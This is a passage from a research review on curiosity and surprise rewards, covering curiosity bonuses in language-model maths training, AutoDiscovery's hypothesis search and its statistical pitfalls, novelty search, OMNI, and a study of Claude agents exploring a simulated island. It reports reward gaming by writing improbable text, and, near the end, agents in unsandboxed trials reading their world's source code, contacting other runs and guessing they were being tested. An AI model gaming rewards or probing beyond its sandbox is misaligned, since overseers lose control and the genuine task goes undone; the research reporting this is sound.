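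The same need for outside information appears in the opposite of the noisy-TV problem, where an agent earns its reward by avoiding surprise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others hold that brains work to minimise surprise, and critics object that such a creature should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection. The standard answer, explained in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on what a creature's model leads it to expect. People expect to eat, drink and move about, so they leave a dark room because a long stay would surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in the dark. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that this kind of answer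 could explain any behaviour, since one could equally say that people dance because they predict that they will not stay still. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, respond that a drive to explore follows from the mathematics itself when a creature plans over longer sequences of actions. This drive may get the creature out of the room, but if it explores only to gain information, it could still stop to read the telephone directory. To avoid that, it needs expectations about the life it is supposed to lead, and Sun and Firestone argue in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that these expectations are really desires.

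## Curiosity rewards in language-model training and automated science

Since 2025, researchers have extended these formulas from mazes and games to language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, a curiosity bonus rewards a model for trying unusual lines of reasoning. In automated science, surprise determines which hypothesis a system tests next. Rambling text in training and chance patterns in scientific data are the counterparts of the noisy TV's static.

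### A bonus for unlikely solutions

A common way to train a language model on mathematics is to let it write several solutions to each problem and reward those with the correct final answer. Early in training, the model often settles on one approach and stops trying others. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity bonus to counter this.

The first attempt counted visits using hash codes computed from a numerical summary of each solution's meaning. Most solutions received the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

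Their first working bonus uses the model's own probabilities instead. For a solution $o$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $q$, it is

$$B(q,o)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q)$$

$\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, so $B$ is the average surprisal per token. A solution receives 0.11 if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5.

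The model can raise this bonus by writing text to which it assigns low probability, which is a clear example of action-triggered noise. If it assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, the bonus for each token drawn at random would be about 11.5.

Dai and colleagues anticipate this and cap the bonus:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

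The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ limits it to a fraction of the task reward $r$, and the weight $\omega_t$ usually shrinks during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, $\kappa=4$ and $\omega_t=1$. A correct solution then earns between 1 and 1.25, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.75, so a wrong solution cannot outscore a correct one, however much nonsense it contains.

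The cap gives less protection on problems the model cannot solve. GRPO, one of the algorithms Dai and colleagues used, compares solutions to the same problem by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four wrong solutions, three with a bonus of 0.05 and one with a bonus of 0.15. Without the bonus, all four would score zero and the model would learn nothing. With the bonus, the first three score −0.58 and the fourth +1.73, so training makes the oddest wrong solution more likely. Shrinking all the bonuses tenfold would barely change these scores, because the standard deviation shrinks too. Dai and colleagues present the same mechanism as an advantage because it penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

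They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The average score depended on how they reduced the weight $\omega_t$:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 48.2 |
| With a constant bonus | 48.2 |
| With a bonus that shrinks linearly | 48.7 |
| With a bonus that shrinks along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| With a strong bonus that drops abruptly | 50.6 |

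The best schedule gained 2.4 points. On the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, it gained 2.5 points, or less than one extra problem per attempt. The share of 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, which would be consistent with its solutions having become more varied. But 50.6 was the highest score among four schedules compared on the same tests, so it probably overstates the gain slightly.

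The second bonus resembles ensemble disagreement. Several estimators predict how much reward a partly written solution will earn, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. If every estimator predicts zero reward for a passage of gibberish, the passage earns no bonus, however unlikely its words are. The bonus raised the average score from 46.5 with PPO alone to 48.6 with 16 estimators, but by only 0.1 with two.

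### Rambling as static

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. With a constant bonus, Dai and colleagues saw a milder problem in which the randomness of the model's word choices kept fluctuating instead of settling, and the average gain disappeared. This shows that a permanent reward for unlikely text can cancel its own benefit, but not that the model wrote incoherent text.

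A model can also increase its reward by writing longer solutions if each step earns a separate bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) points out that adding up these bonuses overstates the uncertainty about the whole solution. If 100 independent steps each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 10, but the separate bonuses add up to 100. Its method averages over tokens before taking the square root, so extra length alone doesn't increase the bonus.

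It also excludes some text from the bonus. When a model solves mathematics problems without tools, the Python code it writes cannot run, so the designers treat that code as noise. This works because they know in advance what is irrelevant to the task, just as the designer of a maze could remove the television from it.

Other methods change what counts as new. *ExTra* (2026) uses sentence embeddings to measure how much whole solutions differ in meaning, which should reward unusual ideas more than unusual wording. For agents that act over many turns, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises observations that add nothing to what the agent knows about its environment. This discourages the agent from revisiting what it already knows, but a page of random text might escape the penalty because it would be new every time. According to the survey, it is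 an open question whether pseudo-counts and prediction errors capture meaningful novelty in reasoning.

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. A system that chooses its own research questions has no such check, so it has to rely much more on its measure of surprise.

### AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, receives a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, have it search for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's beliefs. The original version works as follows:

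1. The language model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about the result.
2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The model writes and runs the code for the analysis, and further prompts make it check and summarise the output.
4. The system asks about the hypothesis 30 more times, now with the results in the prompt.
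5. The search earns a reward of 1 if the average belief has crossed one half, and 0 otherwise.

The system represents each belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. If the model answers "true" $k$ times out of $n$ before the analysis and $k'$ times out of $n$ afterwards, the two beliefs are

$$\text{before: }\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k),\qquad \text{after: }\mathrm{Beta}(1+k+k',\;1+2n-k-k')$$

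The mean of $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ is $a/(a+b)$. If the model answers "true" 24 times before and 3 times after, the mean falls from $25/32=0.78$ to $28/62=0.45$, and the search is rewarded. The information gain, which the paper calls Bayesian surprise, is about 7.6 nats, but the original search used only whether the belief had crossed one half.

Adding the two sets of answers stops the model from discarding its earlier belief. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, which the model initially gave a probability of 0.96. After it was shown 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone implied 0.51, as if it had no earlier belief. Combining them with its original answers gave 0.74.

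The search builds a tree in which each hypothesis can lead to others that the model proposes after reading the earlier results. To decide where to continue, the system gives each hypothesis $H$ a score:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(H)=\frac{\text{surprises at or below }H}{N(H)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\text{parent of }H)}{N(H)}}$$

$N(H)$ is the number of visits to that part of the tree. The first term favours lines of research that have often produced surprises. The second term, weighted by $C$, is a bonus for rarely visited lines and has the same $1/\sqrt N$ form as the count bonus.

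The researchers ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared the tree search with four simpler ways of proposing hypotheses: independently, in a single chain, by always continuing from the most successful result, and by keeping the best eight at each level. The tree search found 5–29% more surprises and came first on 17 of the datasets. When the system used o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the tree search did no better than always continuing from the most successful result.

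Human raters also agreed that 67% of the results classed as surprising were surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively. This is good evidence that measuring a change in the model's belief works better than asking it whether a hypothesis is surprising. However, the raters, described in the paper's summary as "domain experts", were recruited through the survey platform Prolific and had a master's degree or PhD in a scientific or technical field. They typically took 20 minutes to rate 20 hypotheses, and some had little familiarity with the dataset.

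The raters reported in the survey how strongly they believed each hypothesis, so "surprising" presumably means the result contradicted their belief. A mistaken result can do that just as well as a correct one.

In a February 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answers with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model with a moderate belief had answered "true" too often. They also made the reward proportional to the change in belief. Neither change tests whether a surprising result is true.

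### Chance patterns in a fixed dataset

Suppose a medical dataset includes the last digit of each patient's telephone number, which has nothing to do with blood pressure. If a search tests whether the digit predicts blood pressure in 100 separate subgroups, such as women over 60 or smokers in one town, about five tests will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Each of these results contradicts the firm expectation that the digit is irrelevant, so it looks like a surprise. The search can nearly always define another subgroup to test, much as the agent with the remote control can always change the channel.

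These patterns arise by chance, but they stay the same when the search repeats the analysis. A reward for learning progress would not filter them out, because the agent can learn them, as it could learn the telephone directory but not static. AutoDiscovery's belief is about whether the given dataset supports the hypothesis, so a chance pattern in that dataset is a correct finding. It becomes an error when someone takes it as a claim about patients in general. The instructions for proposing experiments even encourage the model to analyse subsets of the data, because these create "unique interesting context".

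Suppose a search tests 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If the tests detect 80% of true effects and have a false-positive rate of 5%, they confirm 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones. A search rewarded for each confirmation would get 86% of its reward from false positives.

Suppose each hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true before the test, and a significant result is 16 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one. After a significant result, an ideal Bayesian would raise the probability to only 14%. But if AutoDiscovery's language model answers "false" 30 times before the test and "true" 30 times after it, the average belief rises from 0.03 to exactly 0.50, which counts as a surprise. The formula treats the 30 answers as independent evidence, although they all come from reading the same analysis. The fault is therefore in how the system measures belief,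 not in the idea of Bayesian surprise.

The opposite error, rejecting a true hypothesis, may matter even more, because in most of AutoDiscovery's surprises the model stopped rating a hypothesis as likely to be true. Suppose a search tests 1,000 plausible hypotheses, of which 900 are true. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the tests fail to confirm 180 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so 65% of the apparent refutations are wrong. In small subgroups, where power might be only 50%, the share rises to 83%.

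For false confirmations, the usual remedies work as follows in the example with 10 true hypotheses, assuming a standard two-sided test:

| Procedure | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Repeating significant results on new data of the same size | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Splitting the data and requiring significance in both halves | 2.6 | 2.5 | 51% |
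| One test at the 0.1% level | 3.1 | 1.0 | 76% |

Retesting the findings on new data keeps most of the true ones, but new data may be expensive or impossible to get. Holding back half of the data reduces power because each test has half the sample. A stricter threshold gives the highest share of true findings in the table, but that result depends on the search having run exactly 1,000 tests and reported them all. If the model tried several versions of each analysis and kept the most striking, the actual error rate would be higher.

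AutoDiscovery's instructions require none of these remedies. A reviewing step checks whether the code followed the plan, and two annotators judged 98% of 175 analyses of one dataset to be faithful to their plans. But an analysis can follow its plan and still find a chance pattern. The language model may correct for multiple tests within one analysis, but that correction does not account for the other 499 hypotheses.

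*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) builds the stricter threshold into the software. In its example, a system tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. The program updates a running error budget with every test and adjusts the next threshold accordingly, and the language model cannot skip this step. The paper warns that no such correction helps if the model has accidentally trained on the validation data. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to actively look for ways a claim could fail, because a significant result on one dataset does not verify the claim. Someone still has to check the statistics, since *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that language-model agents can make subtle errors of inference even when the hypothesis test is well defined.

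In Yuh, Park and Choi's *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes types of equation that might describe a system. A numerical program, rather than the language model, then fits the equations and calculates how probable each one is. To decide between them, the program chooses the next experiment by its expected information gain. On four benchmarks, the method predicted more accurately than other language-model agents. Its protection against noise is only as good as its statistical model of the noise, and it studies a system that someone has already chosen.

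### A surprise that never wears off

In the prediction-error loop, the world model trains on each outcome, so a familiar room stops producing a reward. AutoDiscovery's original procedure omits this step. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the system elicits the model's initial belief without showing it the search's earlier findings. If the search finds that a fish species evolves faster in warm rivers, the same result for a closely related species can count as a new surprise. Such an agent could keep getting rewards from a television with only ten channels, because it would not learn from what it had already seen.

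Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured the effect in five datasets. Before asking for the initial belief, they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The number of surprises fell by about 37%, from 85 to 53 per run of 200 hypotheses. The earlier results removed more than half of the original surprises but created some new ones. In a smaller check, experts judged that earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

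Correcting the reward barely changed the number of surprises that met the stricter standard. The improvement came from changing which hypotheses the system could test. It discarded near-duplicates and hypotheses about which earlier results had changed the model's belief, then chose the remaining candidate least similar to previous ones. Together, these changes produced 31% more surprises than the original search. This fits the earlier finding that a harmless reward can still guide exploration poorly.

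The fix also makes replication less likely. Retesting an important result is the best way to find out whether it was a chance pattern, but the new search discards near-duplicates, and a successful replication would earn no reward for surprise. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears.

### Charging for false surprises

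A surprise score can include a penalty for being wrong. Yang and Shi (2026) tested such a score in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*. They had language models propose claims about how design choices affect the accuracy of neural networks, then checked the claims against two benchmarks that list the results for every possible design. One benchmark allows 1,740 claims, of which 198 are true. A claim counts as true there only if the effect has the same direction in three image datasets and reaches a minimum size in each, which is a form of replication.

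Other language models first estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the researchers calibrate these estimates against the full table. A set of claims then scores

$$R=\sum_h\left(T_h-\pi_h\right)$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is the calibrated estimate. A claim with an estimate of 0.2 earns 0.8 if it is true and loses 0.2 if it is false. If the estimates are accurate, a system that picks claims blindly earns zero on average, however improbable they are. The 50 false surprises in the earlier calculation would therefore cost something instead of earning a reward.

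Yang and Shi found a procedure that raised this score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and then, in a separate step, was told to keep 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. This raised the score by 1.77 per set compared with asking for 10 claims directly, and raised the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. However, the same few claims kept recurring, and allowing for this widens the 90% interval for the score increase from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The kept claims also did not match the beliefs the model expressed when asked separately, so the procedure may not work for the reason its instructions suggest.

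The study also shows that a measure of surprise can easily mislead. At first, the researchers asked the other models only how likely an effect was to be higher under a given condition, with no option for "no consistent difference". By that measure, Claude models found more true surprises after reading experimental results. The apparent gain did not hold up when the researchers added that option and rescored the same claims.

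### Surprising, true and important

A finding can be surprising, true or important without being the other two. *DiSARM* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in shopping data, gives the example that people who buy cereal also tend to buy milk. This is true but surprises nobody. The telephone-digit result is surprising but false as a general claim. A real but tiny correlation between shoe colour and commuting time could be both surprising and true without mattering to anyone. The systems differ in which of the three they measure:

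| | Surprising | True | Important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | How unlikely the solution is, or how much reward estimates differ | A program checks the final answer | Not measured; the designer chooses the problems |
| AutoDiscovery, both versions | Change in a language model's belief | Only as support in one dataset | Not part of the reward |
| Yuh and colleagues | Expected information gain | Fit to data and accuracy of predictions | Not measured; the designer chooses the system |
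| Yang and Shi | Other models' estimates | Exact, from a complete table | Not part of the score $R$ |

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) ran AutoDiscovery, their own system StatefulDiscovery, and three others on 40 datasets. A language model rated each claim from 1 to 5 on support (how well the analysis backed it) and value (how much it added to a basic first analysis). Only 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims scored at least 4 on both, compared with 12.3% for an agent with no special search method and 24.5% for StatefulDiscovery. AutoDiscovery's average value score was slightly higher than the plain agent's (2.59 against 2.47), but its average support score was lower (3.70 against 4.22).

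The comparison is not entirely fair to AutoDiscovery. Each system could run code only 40 times per dataset, which gave AutoDiscovery's tree search, designed for 500 hypotheses, few chances to learn which lines of inquiry produce surprises. Chen and colleagues also designed both the winning system and the scoring method, although two human annotators broadly agreed with the automatic ratings. StatefulDiscovery checks for artefacts and alternative explanations before it makes a claim, but only within the same dataset, so its support score does not show that a finding would replicate.

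Another system in the same comparison, OpenEvolve, repeatedly rewrites its analysis program and keeps the versions that another model rates highly. Its claims scored highest for support (4.78) but lowest for value (1.44). About a fifth of them merely described the available data or its format.

The human ratings in the original AutoDiscovery study give another reason to doubt that surprise leads to important findings. People rated the hypotheses about equally interesting (0.73–0.76 on a 0–1 scale) and equally useful (0.78–0.80) whichever of the four rewards had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that rewarding surprise produced more surprising findings but not more important ones.

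## Leaving the judgement of interest to a model

Some researchers think a model trained on enough human writing can recognise what is interesting even if nobody can write a formula for it, so they don't accept that interest is too subjective to guide a search. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had already argued for years that fixed objectives often hinder discovery.

### Selecting for new behaviour

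Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, worked with evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Normally, "best" means closest to the objective. In their method, *novelty search*, it means behaving least like anything the search has already found:

1. The designer chooses how to describe a behaviour in numbers. For a simulated robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it ended up.
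2. The algorithm runs each new robot and compares its behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. The robot's score is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:
$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$
4. Robots with the highest scores produce the next generation, and any robot whose score exceeds a threshold enters the archive.

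In the maze, the distance was squared. Suppose $k$ is 10 and many robots have already ended within 2 units of the same corner. Another robot that ends at that corner scores at most about 4, while one that ends at least 50 units from every earlier robot scores at least 2,500.

Lehman and Stanley compared this score with the obvious objective, finishing as close as possible to the goal. Their mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. A third version of the algorithm selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

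| | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Two-legged robots trained with novelty search also walked farther, covering 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance.

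Lehman and Stanley explain these results by *stepping stones*, the intermediate results that a solution builds on. A stepping stone often looks nothing like the solution. To escape from a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them more tightly. A walking robot needs to swing its legs rhythmically, but early attempts at this make it fall over, so an algorithm that rewards distance discards them in favour of robots that fall a long way forwards. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because the objective then gives less information about where to search.

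They do not claim that novelty search is better in general. Novelty search applies no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an objective to refine what it finds.

### Someone has to choose the distance

Novelty search arguably has an objective too, since it maximises $\rho$, and a person has to choose the distance used to compute $\rho$. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", as an ordinary objective must.

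Their experiments show how much the choice can matter. When they described each robot only by how far it ended from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so this description hid the intermediate steps towards it. However, the choice does not have to be precise. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of one did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions.

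Choosing a distance is also much easier than planning a route. The designer has to know that location matters in a maze, but not which locations lead to the goal. So the objection is right that someone must specify something, but the specification can be fairly vague.

The description of the robot's behaviour still has to exclude endless trivial variety. With two outer walls missing, a robot could leave the maze and get a high score for each new spot in the empty space outside, much as a curious agent can get rewards from endless new pictures. Static would have the same effect if the description included what the robot sees. Any two frames of the 200-pixel screen differ in about 100 pixels. Even after 10,000 frames, a new frame would usually differ from the most similar one in the archive in more than 70 pixels, so a robot watching the screen would keep scoring well. Describing the robot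 by its position alone avoids this problem because the designer has already decided that the screen does not matter.

Even in an enclosed maze, the search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places long after one has reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find these robots underwhelming, and they leave the difference between complicated and interesting behaviour to later research.

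### A language model picks the tasks

Lehman and Stanley returned to this gap with a new tool in Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*. The paper starts from a weakness of learning progress: an agent can keep improving at tasks that are not worth learning, such as rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. OMNI asks a language model to remove such tasks:

1. The system regularly tests the agent on every task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. The difference between them measures learning progress.
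2. The language model receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and a few examples of how to choose. It then labels each remaining task interesting or boring.
3. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
4. The agent trains on tasks drawn according to these weights, and the process repeats.

Leaving out an adjustment that favours tasks with low success rates, the chance of training on task $i$ is roughly

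$$P(i)\propto m_i\left|\,p_i^{\text{recent}}-p_i^{\text{gradual}}\right|$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. Suppose an agent is making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Learning progress alone would give the interesting tasks 14% of the training. With the language model's labels, they get more than 99%.

Those are the numbers of tasks in the first experiment, which used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The 15 interesting tasks came from the original game. The researchers created the 90 boring ones by changing quantities, as in "collect 7 wood", and added 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. They then tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The kitchen allows infinitely many tasks, so there GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote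 the code that checks whether the agent has completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

| | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, a task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20%. In the kitchen, the threshold was 60%. The version that used a language model did almost as well in Crafter and BabyAI as one that used correct labels supplied by the researchers.

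"Correct" here means that the model's answers matched the researchers' labels. The researchers had decided in advance that repeats are boring and had shown the model examples, which makes Crafter an easy test of judgement. But OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks than the agents guided by learning progress did, presumably because learning to collect one piece of wood makes it easier to collect seven. The benefit therefore does not depend entirely on accepting the labels.

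The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The learning-progress agent drew from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult, while the researchers instructed GPT-4 to suggest tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. OMNI may therefore have done better mostly because its tasks were at a more suitable difficulty. The researchers also evaluated each method only on the tasks it had sampled.

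A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write the code for entire environments. The model cannot process every earlier task at once, so it first generates a task from a small group of related ones. A language model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is still interesting. This resembles novelty search, with a language model's judgement in place of the distance measure. *OMNI-EPIC* compares the process to a researcher having an idea and then checking the literature. The method relies on the observation that evaluating a good solution is often easier for a model than producing one.

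### A judge that can be wrong

OMNI supplements the agent's own experience with outside information from a language model. The model was trained on what people write about telephone directories, so it could label "read the next entry" boring before the agent has read any entries.

The model contributes a general idea of human interests. A designer who wants the agent to find the exit and one who wants it to find a plumber's number will get the same advice unless they state their goals in the prompt. OMNI's prompt gives the goal of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". So the designer still specifies what to learn, but in ordinary language, and the model fills in the details.

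It can fill them in wrongly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 proposes a sensible next task for the agent, slicing a potato with a knife. The reward code that GPT-4 wrote for this task checks that the potato and the knife have each come into view and that the potato is then sliced, but not that the agent used the knife. If the simulator allows slicing without one, the agent could complete the task and learn nothing about knives.

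Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Many people in the earlier experiments kept clicking through random pictures or guessing at monsters that followed no rule. A model trained on what people write about boredom may be a better guide than their clicks, but none of these studies compared the two.

A model of interest can also be exploited. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to happen to any model of interest. In their example, a task generator trained to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting might learn to write exciting descriptions of trivial ones. They suggest regularly correcting the model with human ratings, which would keep people involved for as long as the search continues.

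Their experiments put little optimization pressure on the judge. The agent earned rewards for completing tasks, not for making them sound interesting, and nobody trained the task generator to produce tasks that the judge would rate highly. The strong results therefore show that a language model can filter tasks, but not that its judgements would remain reliable if used as a reward. AutoDiscovery gives some reason for doubt, since rewarding results that a language model rated as interesting did not produce results that people found more interesting.

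### Thirteen agents on an island

OMNI still measures learning progress and rewards the agent for each completed task. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) does neither. The MIT study examines what a capable language model does in an unfamiliar world when nobody gives it a task.

Claude Code, a programming assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, controlled a body on a simulated island. The island had hills, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text description of every object and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Thirteen copies spent thirty hours there, each alone on its own island.

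Every hour, the software restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of events and a file of techniques and knowledge. Another file described its character: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

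The agents climbed hills, built towers and arranged cubes into letters, stars and clocks. They used the rock as a bowling ball and the ring as a basketball hoop. Eight reached the top of the Spire. Almost all the agents found that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, an effect the researchers had built in for them to discover.

Some of the behaviour looked like research. One agent tested whether a cube thrown in mid-jump would keep the speed of the jump. According to its notes, a gentle upward throw reached a height of about 9 units from the ground and about 26 during a jump. The agent then predicted that a cube thrown while the agent was falling would rise less than one thrown from the ground, and it did.

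Cloos and colleagues had not known that their simulator allowed this. Codex, the OpenAI coding assistant that generated the simulator's script, had added the rule without being asked. Six or seven of the thirteen agents found the technique (the paper gives both numbers). The discovery was new to the designers, but it was small (a line of code) and easy to test.

Another agent recorded that it had juggled two cubes for 50 cycles, then found that the attempt had lasted 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to come down. It had been catching each cube almost as soon as it let go. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It had already built a monument to an earlier juggling success that was probably false for the same reason.

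### Testing what they had learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the thirteen agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen new agents whose memory files were empty. Both groups had the same model weights, so any difference had to come from the files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; best result 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; best result 6 |
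| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

To find out which knowledge mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files and ran the edited and original versions five times on each task. One agent normally built about six towers. Without its notes on making cubes from the rock, it built about two, the most it could build from the original twelve cubes. Its other scores did not change. A second agent took 60 seconds to throw a cube onto the Spire when it had its notes on jumping and throwing, and 19 minutes when it didn't. But it put more objects on the Spire after the deletion, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

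Deleting a note could also help. A third agent had recorded that placing cubes on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers after the false note was deleted.

These deletions are good evidence that the agents learned something and that their notes stored what they learned, although they cover only three agents, which the researchers selected. The comparison with new agents is weaker evidence about curiosity, because thirty hours of practice would probably help however the agents had spent it. The study has no group that spent thirty hours on assigned tasks or a checklist of experiments, so it cannot show that free exploration teaches more than directed exploration.

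### Twenty-five drawings and a row of dots

The variety did not last in every run. The agent that tested throwing in mid-jump spent roughly its last fifteen hours laying patterns on the ground, usually a different one each hour, and finished with a series of constellations. Another agent drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose a new one, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat.

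This is close to novelty search, with the list as the archive and the figure's name as the description of behaviour. It also resembles the endless screen of learnable pictures, because there is always another shape to draw and the agent learns little about the island from each one. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of the drawings. They succeed as play by the standard of Cloos and colleagues, who treat repetition with variation as one of four signs of play, along with self-made rules, make-believe and goals that the agent readily changes.

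The second agent stayed on the ground because it had noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its future self not to waste time on it. It never stood on a raised platform in thirty hours, while the other twelve agents all recorded how to jump onto one. Like an overestimate of noise, the note kept the agent away from the evidence that would have corrected the error.

Some agents also did nothing for long periods except answer the automatic message with a single dot. This was worse in earlier trials without the hourly reset, when agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Part of the variety therefore came from the schedule, which gave each agent a fresh start thirty times.

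In early trials without a secure sandbox, some agents explored beyond the island. They read the source code that defined their world, and found other runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The researchers then isolated the agents, so the published behaviour comes from agents without access to the source code or other runs.

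The island had no television or other source of endless noise, so the study does not test whether noise can hold such an agent's attention indefinitely. A language model might try a remote control a few times, write down that the channels are random, and leave, or it might invent a pattern. One agent decided that the ring flew farther than the cubes because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air. An agent that invents such explanations too easily could keep returning to the noise to test new ones.

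### Curiosity without an objective, or an objective from elsewhere

On one reading, the island shows curiosity without an objective. No formula scored the agents' actions, and no training took place during the runs. The agents chose, changed and dropped their own goals, and the thirteen runs developed differently despite identical starts. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file about curiosity and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs could miss a moderate difference, but the file does not seem to have been essential.

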